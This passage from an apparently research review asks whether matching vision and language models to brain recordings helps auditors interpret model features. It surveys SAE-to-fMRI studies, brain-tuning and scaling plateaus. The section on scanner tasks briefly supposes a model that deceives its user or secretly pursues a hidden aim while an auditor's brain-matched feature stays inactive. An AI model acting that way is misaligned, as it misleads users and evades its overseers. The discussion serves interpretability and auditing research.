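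The link with behaviour may also arise simply because units and neurons that carry little information about objects are both hard to predict and irrelevant to an object task. This could apply to brains as well as models, so the link need not reflect a difference between them. Muzellec and Kar found that monkey IT neurons were better at predicting human behaviour if other monkeys' neurons predicted them well.

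*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* found that a network's units for faces, bodies or scenes are neither necessary nor sufficient for the network to predict activity in the brain regions that respond to the same things. An auditor who finds a face unit therefore can't assume the unit works like the brain's face area.

### Are the brain-like parts easier to read?

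A unit's link with behaviour or match with IT does not prove that people can understand it. The most relevant evidence comes from *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026), a study of 162 vision models. For each model, Mahner and colleagues measured how similar its representations of 22,248 THINGS photographs were to one another, then broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red objects. Mahner and colleagues then checked how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

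Participants labelled each of 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions that were most specific to one model, but for 4% of the most widely shared ones. The shared dimensions also matched the brain better. Models with more of them predicted macaque IT more accurately (a correlation of 0.74), and within each model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted IT better than the other half.

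This partly fills the gap left by the experiments on readable features, none of which compared readability with cortical recordings. It supports the hope that the brain-like parts of a model are the ones people can read. But the evidence is indirect, because it connects readability to brain similarity through how widely models share a dimension. A more direct test would compare each dimension's label with how well it matches IT. Participants also judged only what kind of pattern they saw, and people can be confident about DINOv2's features while misreading them. The method also can't recover features in superposition, so an SAE might separate some of the unreadable dimensions into clear features.

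The same study gives a reason not to read only the brain-like part of a model. Mahner and colleagues measured how much of each model's similarity table they lost when they removed a dimension. Shared dimensions were hardly more important than model-specific ones (a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model). An auditor who read only the more widely shared half would miss roughly half of what organises the model's representation.

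### Making a model easier to predict from the brain

If foreign units are the problem, one possible solution is to train networks to have fewer of them. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to do this without training on any brain data. They used spectral regularisation, which controls how a network spreads its activity over different dimensions.

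Sort the dimensions of a stage's activity from the one that varies most across images to the one that varies least. The share of the variance in dimension $i$ falls roughly as

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

If this held from the first dimension on, the tenth would have 32% as much variance as the first when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only 3% when $\alpha$ is 1.5. A higher $\alpha$ therefore concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. Kostousov and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same photograph, and added a penalty

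$$\lambda \, |\alpha - \hat{\alpha}|$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the value they wanted and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They then compared the networks with recordings from macaque IT.

In the group with the highest $\alpha$, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the cost to forward predictivity as modest, but their combined score suggests that it was larger. With $F$ for the forward score and $R$ for the reverse score, they calculate

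$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

which rose from about 20% to 31%. Putting in the two reverse scores gives a forward score of about 60% before and 33% after. These estimates are rough, especially the first, because they come from rounded averages over several networks. Even so, the loss was probably ten points or more.

The reverse score may have improved mainly because the networks became simpler. Kostousov and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions as

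$$\frac{(\sum_i p_i)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four dimensions with equal variance count as 4, but if one has 70% of the variance and the others 10% each, they count as only 1.9. This effective number of dimensions fell as $\alpha$ rose. A limited set of recording sites (here at most 168) can predict a simple representation more easily than a complicated one. Earlier work put $\alpha$ at about 1 in the visual cortex, but the score kept improving as $\alpha$ rose above that value. The networks that IT predicted best therefore had a steeper spectrum than the brain's.

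A simpler network might still be easier to audit, but the improvement was smallest in the units where an auditor would most want it. The reverse score reached 45% among the fifth of units that IT predicted best. The worst-predicted fifth gained much less, and IT still predicted them poorly. The experiment covered one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings, and it didn't test whether people found the units easier to read.

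The reverse score is also an average over units, measured on a fixed set of images. A feature that is almost never active on those images therefore hardly affects it or an RSA score. Pushing variance into the leading dimensions could leave such a feature in place but make it even less active, and so harder to detect.

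## What do brain recordings reveal about the features of language models?

A brain score sums up a whole layer of a language model in one number, so it doesn't show which of the layer's features resemble anything in the brain. Several groups have recently tried to find out by predicting brain recordings of people listening or reading from sparse features instead of the model's raw activity. They have learned a fair amount about what the brain responds to but less about the models, because they usually had labels for the features already and used them to interpret the brain.

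### From a story to a brain map

Suppose someone listens to a story in a brain scanner. Researchers give the same text to a language model and record how active each SAE feature is on each word. A feature for physical objects might be strongly active on "dog" and inactive on "across".

The researchers then have to match words to scans. The scanner records the whole brain about once every two seconds, and the blood-oxygen signal peaks roughly five seconds after the neural activity behind it. If the listener hears "dog" ten seconds into the story, the signal will peak at around fifteen seconds. To allow for this, researchers spread each feature's activity over the seconds that follow:

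$$x_i(t) = \sum_w f_i(w)\, h(t - t_w)$$

Here $f_i(w)$ is the activity of feature $i$ on word $w$, $t_w$ is the time of the word, and $h$ is the typical rise and fall of the blood signal. The result is the signal a voxel would show if it responded only to that feature. Ridge regression then finds the combination of these signals that best predicts each voxel, and the researchers test it on stories left out of the fitting. If features about places predict one area and features about emotions predict another, the researchers can map which features predict which areas.

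Raw activity works less well for this purpose. Alicia Zeng and Jack Gallant explain in *Disentangling Superpositions* (2025) that when concepts share directions, different sets of weights can give identical predictions, so the weights don't reveal which concept a voxel responds to. They gave each concept its own dimension, and the Gallant Lab's summary (2025) reports that this version predicted the recordings as well as the dense one.

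Because each feature's activity is added up over the words in a scan, the expected signal rises for almost every feature when the speaker talks faster. A feature that was equally active on every word would only track the number of words, but it could still predict activity in any brain area that responds to the pace of speech.

### The 94% result

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used two language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, and brain recordings of eight people who each heard 27 stories, about six hours in total. GPT-4 sorted the SAE features into five groups based on the 20 words that most activated each one. Semantic features had words that shared a meaning ("sad", "joy", "furious"), syntactic features had words that shared a grammatical role, and lexical features had words that shared a form, such as the ending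 "-ment". Prediction features tracked the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the rest were labeled "other". Two graduate students checked a sample and agreed with 82% of the semantic labels.

Layer 24 of GPT-2 XL matched the brain best, and the semantic features there reached 94% of the correlation that all the features reached together. The comparisons make this less impressive:

| Predictors | Correlation with recordings | Share of the top row |
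|---|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 | 94% |
| Answers to about 100 yes-or-no questions about the text | 0.278 | 91% |
| Random features with the same total variance | 0.213 | 70% |
| The same number of random features | 0.198 | 65% |
| Four standard ratings of each word, such as how concrete it is | 0.194 | 64% |
| All features except the semantic ones | 0.189 | 62% |

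The semantic features clearly beat random ones, so their advantage doesn't come only from how many there are. But the non-semantic features alone reach 62%, which means the groups overlap a lot. Guo and colleagues calculate that only about half of the variance the model explains is unique to the semantic features. The full model's correlation of 0.304 amounts to just 9% of the variance in the recordings, before any correction for noise.

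About 100 yes-or-no questions predicted the brain recordings nearly as well as some 6,700 semantic features from the SAE, and the difference wasn't significant. The recordings seem to reflect mostly broad aspects of meaning that a short list can cover, and the SAE's thousands of finer distinctions seem to add little to the predictions.

Guo and colleagues tested on whole stories left out of the fitting, which avoids the leak between neighbouring sentences that inflated earlier language scores. They don't report a score for an untrained model or for speech rate alone. Speech rate probably can't explain why semantic features beat random ones, since both would benefit from it. It might help explain why predictors as different as random features and four word ratings all score about 0.2.

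Their best evidence that the features capture something about the brain is a prediction they made in advance. From three earlier lines of brain research, they listed which of five regions should respond to which of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. The list had ten of the 25 possible combinations. Seven combinations were significant, and six of those were on the list. A random list of ten would include at least six of the seven less than 1% of the time.

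Two further checks are harder to accept. Removing the semantic features reportedly lowers the variance explained by 0.14, but the full model explains only 0.092. The features are also said to predict how long people look at each word. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding 50 predictors, which improved the fit by 24.7 units of log-likelihood, but 50 useless predictors would improve it by about 25 on average.

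### A few general features do most of the work

Speech rate is less of a worry in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026), because every sentence in the experiment had the same number of words. Eight people heard 200 separate sentences three times each. The language model was Gemma-2-2B. Every prediction also included surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the words were according to the model, so the SAE features had to improve the predictions beyond what sentence difficulty could explain.

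The features added nothing to surprisal's predictions in voxels that earlier work had found to prefer hard sentences. They helped a great deal in voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences, and the same features recurred across voxels. For example, a feature for scenery went with a weaker response in 156 of the 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences. On average, 18 features per voxel predicted the response about as well as the model's raw activity, while features taken from mismatched sentences did worse. Two other datasets, one from people reading and one from people hearing stories, showed a similar division between regions driven by difficulty and regions driven by content.

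Lepori and colleagues used a "Matryoshka" SAE, which is trained so that its first 128 features roughly reconstruct the model's activity on their own and later groups add finer detail. Those 128 features make up 0.4% of the dictionary, yet they predicted the brain recordings better than the remaining 30,000 or so combined.

This is good evidence that the model and the brain share some broad organisation. It is less helpful with rare features, because two thirds of the dictionary's features were not active on any of the 200 sentences, so the recordings can't show whether those features have a counterpart in the brain. Only 828 features, or 2.5%, helped predict any voxel in the language network. Lepori and colleagues also point out that voxels are a coarse measure, which may favour general features even if individual neurons are more specific.

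The features chosen for any one voxel are not very stable, either. When Lepori and colleagues split the set of sentences in half and repeated the analysis on each half, only about a fifth of the features chosen for a typical voxel were chosen in both. The patterns across many voxels were much more consistent.

### Does a brain match help anyone label a feature?

Both studies labelled the features first, then used the labels to work out what the voxels respond to. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the features, while Lepori and colleagues wrote their own labels after looking at Neuronpedia, a public website that shows which texts activate a feature. This approach can produce new findings about the brain. Lepori and colleagues found a scattered group of voxels that respond to sentences about people. In five of the eight participants, most of these voxels lay near the left temporoparietal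 junction, an area that other studies link to thinking about what someone else believes.

An auditor would need to make the opposite inference, from where a feature matches the brain to what the feature means. Feature 44 in the same study shows how this can go wrong. It is active on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words a language model reads.) But it was also one of the two most common predictors of the language network, and it was higher for simple sentences. Someone who knew only this might label it "easy language". It was higher for simple sentences because the study averaged each feature over the sentence. An activity of 10 on the first token becomes 1.0 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.7 in one of 14, and rare words break into more tokens, which lowers the average. The match with the brain is real, but it comes from the averaging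 and is almost no evidence of what the feature does in the model.

Knowing which brain region a feature matches also barely narrows down what the feature represents. Lepori and colleagues took the features that predicted one voxel and used them to predict others. The features worked about equally well for voxels in the same region of the language network (0.51) and in other regions (0.50). Guo and colleagues did find differences between regions, some of them outside the core language network, but only between categories as broad as emotion and location. The texts that activate a feature usually reveal more about it than such a category does.

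A brain match could still be useful if the features that match best were also the easiest for people to read. Guo and colleagues' results are mixed. Semantic features are readable and match well. Lexical features are also readable, and the annotators agreed with 84% of GPT-4's labels for them, but their correlation with the recordings in layer 24 was only 0.019. The "other" features, which had no consistent pattern, reached 0.052. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size, but an auditor who used the brain match as a filter would discard some of the clearest features in the model.

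Some related work also starts with labels and relates them to brain recordings. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) measures how much of the match between audio models and brain recordings is explained by named properties of speech, such as its sounds, grammar and meaning. In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) ask which dimensions of a language model contribute to its match with electrode recordings from people hearing a story.

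A few studies try the opposite direction. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, extracted a set of axes from magnetic recordings of brain activity, then trained small adapters to map a language model's activity onto them. Pushing a small model, TinyLlama, along one axis reliably changed its output. That axis tracked how common a word is, but Andric needed existing word lists to establish this. The label therefore came from text, and word frequency can be looked up without brain recordings.

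The approach looks more promising in vision, where some brain areas have well-known specialities. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* picked out the SAE features that best matched areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food. The pictures that most activated these features showed the expected things, so the brain areas correctly indicated what the features represented. But the pictures alone would have been enough to label the features. The paper's headline similarity of 0.76 is the single best match in one participant, and the average voxel's best match was only about 0.24.

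*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026) comes closer to something an auditor could use. It jointly breaks brain recordings and language-model activity into features and labels each one as shared, specific to the brain or specific to the model. The labels don't show what a feature means, but an auditor could start with the model-specific ones, just as they could start with the units that monkey recordings fail to predict. In both cases, the brain may have a counterpart that the recordings missed.

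None of these studies tested whether brain data helps a person understand a feature. A simple experiment could check this. All participants would see the texts that most activate a feature. One group would also see a map of the brain areas whose activity the feature predicts, and another would see a map for a different feature. Participants would then guess which new sentences activate the original feature. The mismatched map is needed because any brain map, even a wrong one, may make people more confident.

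### Training speech and language models on brain data

Brain-tuning trains an existing model further so that its activity predicts brain recordings better. Much of this work comes from Mariya Toneva's group, which uses recordings of people listening to stories or watching films rather than doing narrow laboratory tasks. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) tuned three families of speech model on fMRI recordings. Two of the three then matched new recordings better in areas that process meaning. Tuning also improved the models' grasp of meaning without harming their basic speech abilities. The researchers attribute this to using voxels from both the auditory cortex and the language areas.

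Moussa and Toneva (2025) later worked on making the gains carry over more widely in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) notes that brain-tuned audio models match higher-level areas outside the auditory cortex better than untuned ones do.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained one language model to match the brain less well and compared it with a model that kept its match. The first model did worse on tests of linguistic ability. A third model, tuned to match the brain better, beat the comparison model in every setting. This suggests that whatever improves the match to the brain is also useful for language. The results don't suggest that the features became clearer, and more capable vision models tended to have less readable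 units.

These papers measured how closely the models matched brain recordings and how well they performed on language tasks. They included no experiment in which people interpreted the models' features before and after tuning, which would be the equivalent of the clicking experiment with DINOv2.

Toneva's own account gives a reason to doubt that tuning would help with this. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) wants to study tuned models to learn about the brain, much as biologists study mice. Toneva writes that the tuned models start to process features of speech that "we haven't even identified yet", and that researchers can then reverse-engineer the models to form new ideas about the auditory cortex. But an auditor would then have a model with more features that nobody has named.

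In Toneva's example of a misleading brain score, researchers also had to understand a feature of the model before they could interpret its match with the brain. Models trained only on written text could predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so the researchers suspected that the models were just tracking word length. When they located that information inside a model and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

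One project aimed at safety more directly by training language models on fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how moral each one was. The project trained four BERT-type models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions and to answer questions from ETHICS, a dataset about everyday right and wrong. Training on the brain data did not consistently improve performance on ETHICS. The largest gain, in one model, was 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

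The failure is weak evidence against the idea, because the training didn't make the models more brain-like. Their brain scores were no better than those of the untuned models, even in regions associated with moral reasoning. The project therefore can't show how a more brain-like model would perform on moral questions, and it didn't examine whether the models' features became easier to interpret.

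### Seven brain networks as a blueprint

Researchers can also use brain data to decide how to divide a model into parts. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues took models that process video, sound and text together and added seven small modules, or "experts", to each. Each expert corresponds to one of the seven large networks in a standard map of the human cortex, such as the visual network and the attention networks.

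Four people had watched the sitcom *Friends* in a brain scanner. Zhang and colleagues cut the episodes into eight-second clips and labelled each with the brain network that was most active relative to its usual level. Another AI model wrote 2,362 questions about the clips, each meant to draw on the abilities of the clip's network. Each expert trained only on the questions for its own network, and then all seven trained together on a public benchmark.

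The experts improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They beat experts that started from random values in 14 of the 15, by an average of 3.3 points. But the random experts weren't trained on the 2,362 *Friends* questions, so the advantage could come from the extra training rather than from how the questions were sorted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training experts on the same questions sorted into random groups.

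The brain labels were also not very reliable. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the clips separately using brain recordings from two pairs of viewers, the two sets of labels matched for 35% of the clips, compared with 14% by chance.

Zhang and colleagues have no evidence that a model with a "visual expert" and an "attention expert" is easier to inspect, because they used only automated tests, with no human raters. On episodes it hadn't trained on, the system sent only 26% to 30% of questions to the expert whose network matched the question's label. That is nearly twice the chance rate, but an auditor who relied on the experts' names to tell which one had handled a question would usually be wrong.

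In another experiment, more relevant to audits, the researchers switched off 98 SAE features in Qwen3-Omni that predicted brain activity well. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 61% to 52%, while switching off 98 comparison features barely changed it. Brain-matching features can therefore affect what a model does. However, the other two models showed almost no such effect, and the comparison features were less active to begin with, so switching them off was a milder change.

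### What people were doing in the scanner

Participants in these studies mostly heard podcasts and audiobooks, read or listened to unconnected sentences, or watched television. Even in the moral-judgment recordings, people were rating what somebody else did. Auditors worry about a model that deceives its user or works towards a hidden aim, but hardly any of this data was recorded while people were doing something similar.

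When a character in a story lies, a listener's brain responds, and a language model might have a feature for lying that closely matches this response. But the recording comes from someone following a lie, not telling one, and a model might represent the two differently. If so, the matching feature could stay inactive while the model misled its user, and there would be no recording to compare with the model's feature for telling lies.

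The choice of brain areas narrows the coverage further. Guo and colleagues looked only at voxels in the language network. Lepori and colleagues cite earlier work which found that non-verbal reasoning about other people's beliefs doesn't engage the core of this network. Reasoning about what others believe is a large part of deceiving someone. When Lepori and colleagues searched outside the network, they found voxels tuned to people, but the matching features were for things like pronouns, emotions and descriptions of public figures.

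Researchers could scan people while they bluff in a game or plan several moves ahead. Such recordings would be closer to what an auditor needs, but people risk little when they lie at an experimenter's request, and a scanning session lasts only an hour or two. An aim that someone secretly pursues for months would be much harder to record, and researchers would need to know about it to recognise it in the data.

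## Do models stay brain-like as they become more capable?

Auditors most need help with the strongest models, which could do the most harm and are the hardest to check. If models become less brain-like as they improve, brain similarity will help least with these models. Early evidence from vision suggested instead that models become more brain-like as they improve.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted responses in IT cortex more accurately. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. These results suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by building better AI.

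### A reversal in vision models

The relationship later seemed to reverse. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) note that in early Brain-Score data, how well a network predicted IT correlated at 0.92 with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, though the link was already weaker among the best networks. Across 104 networks on three of Brain-Score's IT datasets, they found that the more accurate networks predicted IT less well.

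Those datasets use grey pictures, which might put newer networks at a disadvantage because networks usually learn from colour photographs. Linsley and colleagues therefore used recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 colour photographs, but each photograph appeared in many positions, so a different part fell within the neurons' view each time. This produced a map of which parts of a picture the neurons responded to.

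Across 135 networks, predictions of neural responses again got worse as accuracy rose. Transformers, larger training sets, training without labels and adversarial training made no difference. However, one of the paper's examples shows no decline, which is milder than its title suggests. ConvNeXt-tiny, with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the responses as well as ResNetV2-152x4, with 84.9%.

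The maps suggest that this happened because the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that tend to appear near faces. However, the recordings came from patches of IT that mainly respond to faces, so a network could match these neurons poorly and still match the rest of IT.

The decline doesn't look inevitable. Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with the neural harmonizer, which teaches a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. In all three sets of recordings, these networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others did.

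In the 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues reported that Brain-Score results rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, then fell. The best models up to that point explained roughly half of the variance in IT. The researchers also tested hundreds of models from TIMM, a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. On a version of ImageNet that five people had also attempted, 111 models were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

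Among the less accurate TIMM models, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better match to IT. Size, architecture and training data did not explain why some of the more accurate models matched IT better than others.

Linsley and colleagues conclude that the newest networks use new and "often inscrutable" strategies. They found that the parts of a picture a network relies on match the parts people choose less closely once accuracy passes a certain level. But they didn't test whether people could understand the networks' features. The best evidence on that is the separate finding that more accurate models tend to have less readable units.

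The evidence that the match stopped improving is stronger than the evidence that it got worse. The trend lines follow the best-matching models at each level of accuracy. Very few models reach the highest accuracies, and the best of a handful will tend to score lower than the best of a hundred just by chance.

### A plateau instead of a fall

Published models differ in architecture, data and training method all at once, so it is hard to tell what drives a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves and varying the size of the network and the number of pictures separately. They scored the networks on Brain-Score's benchmarks for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. If $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the curves that best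 fit the results were

$$S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where 1 is the best possible score. Putting in some values gives:

| Operations in training | Match with the brain | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

As models and their training sets grow, their match with the brain levels off below half of the maximum, while their match with behaviour keeps rising. Extra training pictures helped more than extra size, and the match improved more for IT than for V1. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that these trends may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

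If this pattern holds, a model's choices can become more human-like without its internals becoming any more like ours. Behavioural and IT scores rose together among 2018 models, but an auditor can't assume they still do.

A larger follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same levelling off in all eight of its datasets, which include electrode recordings from monkeys and several kinds of human brain recording. Different architectures' brain scores also converged with more training. CORnet-S, which has brain-inspired loops, clearly outscored vision transformers when training data was scarce, but transformers could overtake it when data was plentiful. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

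The more accurate networks still had slightly higher average scores, which seems to contradict the reversal. But the curves in both scaling studies can only rise and flatten, so they couldn't have shown scores falling. TIMM models left out of the fitting did follow the curves, which is better evidence against a steep decline.

The plateau may also partly reflect the method used to measure similarity. When the follow-up study replaced the usual linear formula with a more flexible one that shared information between people, the average score on one large fMRI dataset rose from 0.69 to 0.72 without a change to the model. By contrast, training a large vision transformer on brain recordings raised its average score only from 0.539 to 0.547, and the model lost some accuracy.

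*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models with fMRI recordings from people looking at photographs. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more brain-like, and similarity continued to rise among the most accurate models. The correlation was 0.53, which leaves 72% of the variation in brain similarity unexplained, so many accurate models could still have mediocre brain scores.

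Together, the vision studies suggest that brain similarity probably levels off as models become more capable, rather than falling steeply or continuing to rise. A plateau isn't entirely reassuring for an auditor, because a model's score could stay the same while the model adds features that the brain lacks, as Muzellec and Kar's results for larger models suggest.

### Language models and the language network

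Language models' similarity to the brain seems to plateau very early in training. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared eight model sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in training. They used five datasets of brain activity recorded while people read or listened, and tested their predictions of that activity on stories or topics left out of the fitting.

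For the first 128 million tokens, the models matched the language network about as well as untrained ones. The match then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. After that it levelled off or declined. The pattern was similar for small and large models.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then compared this curve with two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, such as the rule that "keys" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language to deal with the world, which they measured with questions about science, everyday physics and social situations. Formal competence tracked the brain match closely and also levelled off early, while functional competence kept growing long after the brain match had levelled off.

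*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports this with a different measure. During training, models came to predict activity in one half of the brain better than in the other. This difference appeared as the models learned grammar, and its timing didn't fit their progress on arithmetic or on matching brackets. One model, trained mostly on English, learned French and Chinese grammar later than English grammar, and the difference also appeared later in those languages.

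These results fit what neuroscientists know about the language network. People with damage confined to it can lose much of their language and still do mathematics or reason about what others believe. There is therefore little reason to expect a model to match this network more closely as its reasoning improves. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with other brain networks, where the match might continue to improve. However, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that some researchers reject separating formal from functional language, and that others think the field relies too heavily on fMRI.

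The match between models and the brain's language network levels off while the models' functional abilities continue to grow. Planning and deception depend mostly on those abilities, so the language network is a less useful reference for auditors. The results of *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* don't change this, because they link the brain match to linguistic competence, not to reasoning.

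Models' word predictions also become less like people's. People slow down at words they don't expect, so AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' predictions with the reading times of 180 people. Early in training, models gave low probability to the words that slowed people down. This agreement declined as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. Late in training, a better brain match in the larger models was associated with lower agreement on reading times.

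### Why other language studies disagree

Several studies have found that larger language models match the brain better. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that, on the whole, they support this finding. In one of those studies, by Richard Antonello and colleagues, each tenfold increase in model size improved the match by about the same amount.

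Larger models also have more units per layer, which gives a regression more predictors. When another study in the review compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 128 units from every model, however large, and found that size didn't reliably predict the match. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from the number of units rather than what they represent. Still another study in the review found that 100 million words of training, roughly what a child might hear, were enough for a near-maximal match.

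The strongest evidence that brain similarity keeps rising with general ability comes from Shen and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.89 between the two across 36 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. But the people in the scanner looked at photographs, while the models read captions. A high similarity score therefore suggests that a model and a brain organise scenes in a similar way, though it is weak evidence about how either processes sentences.

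Both findings could be true. A model's match with the language network might stop improving once it has learned grammar, while its match with areas that represent the contents of a scene keeps rising as it learns more about the world. But Shen and colleagues also tracked Pythia and found that its overall brain similarity was stable after about 10% of training. This is closer to AlKhamissi and colleagues' result than the correlation of 0.89 suggests.

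Another reason for caution is that Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA instead of a fitted prediction. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried CKA on their own data, models scored about as high with random tokens as with the real text, and untrained models scored higher than trained ones. CKA may work better on photographs, but the choice of measure could easily account for part of the disagreement.

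### The Platonic representation hypothesis

There is also a theoretical argument that capable models should become more brain-like. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. For example, a photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" can record the same event, so a vision model and a language model might recover the same structure from them.

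The argument is that as models take on more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them. Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but fewer also work for estimating depth, reading signs and recognising faces. Larger models can also implement more of the possible solutions, so two of them are more likely to find the same best one. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains face similar tasks and data, and should therefore arrive at similar representations.

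For evidence, they checked whether two models place the same items close together. For each item, they took its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that both models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B. If the two lists of ten neighbours for a picture of a dog share three pictures, the dog picture contributes 0.3.

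Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that succeeded at more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which Wikipedia pictures and captions belonged close together. However, the paper's section on brains relies on earlier studies, including work by Yamins and colleagues. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between senses may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

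### The "Aristotelian" reanalysis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is nothing to compare. Suppose two models each have $d$ units and respond to $n$ items completely at random. Their linear CKA should be near zero, but a short calculation shows that on average it is roughly

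$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, this gives 0.43 for models with 768 units and 0.80 for models with 4,096. Real models are less random, so the effect on them is smaller, but it still raises larger models' scores more.

Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

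Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items. They paired each picture with the wrong caption, repeated the whole search for the best layers, and did this many times to find the score $\tau$ that chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if $\tau$ is 0.50.

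They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity scores went with the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

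Better models therefore agree more about which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis. It is weaker because two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but two models with identical neighbours can have different distances.

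A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, so some convergence in distances may remain. But the correction raises doubts about other CKA comparisons across model sizes, possibly including the 0.89 that Shen and colleagues found for language models. How much it affects that result depends on the number of photographs they used and the width of the models.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even real agreement between models wouldn't prove that they represent a single underlying reality. Philosophers of mind have long discussed the disjunction problem: if something in a person's head becomes active both for horses and for cows on a dark night, what makes it a representation of horses? Similarly, two models could agree and still both conflate the same things.

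### Would converging models resemble people?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that better models will become more like people, provided that people also represent the world accurately. The plateau in vision does not easily fit this prediction. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that human brains are limited and that evolution shaped them for particular needs, so a model might become more like us as it improves, then less like us once it surpasses us. Agreement between language models and people's reading times follows this pattern, declining once the models predict words better than people do. On this reading, the hypothesis gives little reason to expect that models more capable than we are will represent the world as we do.

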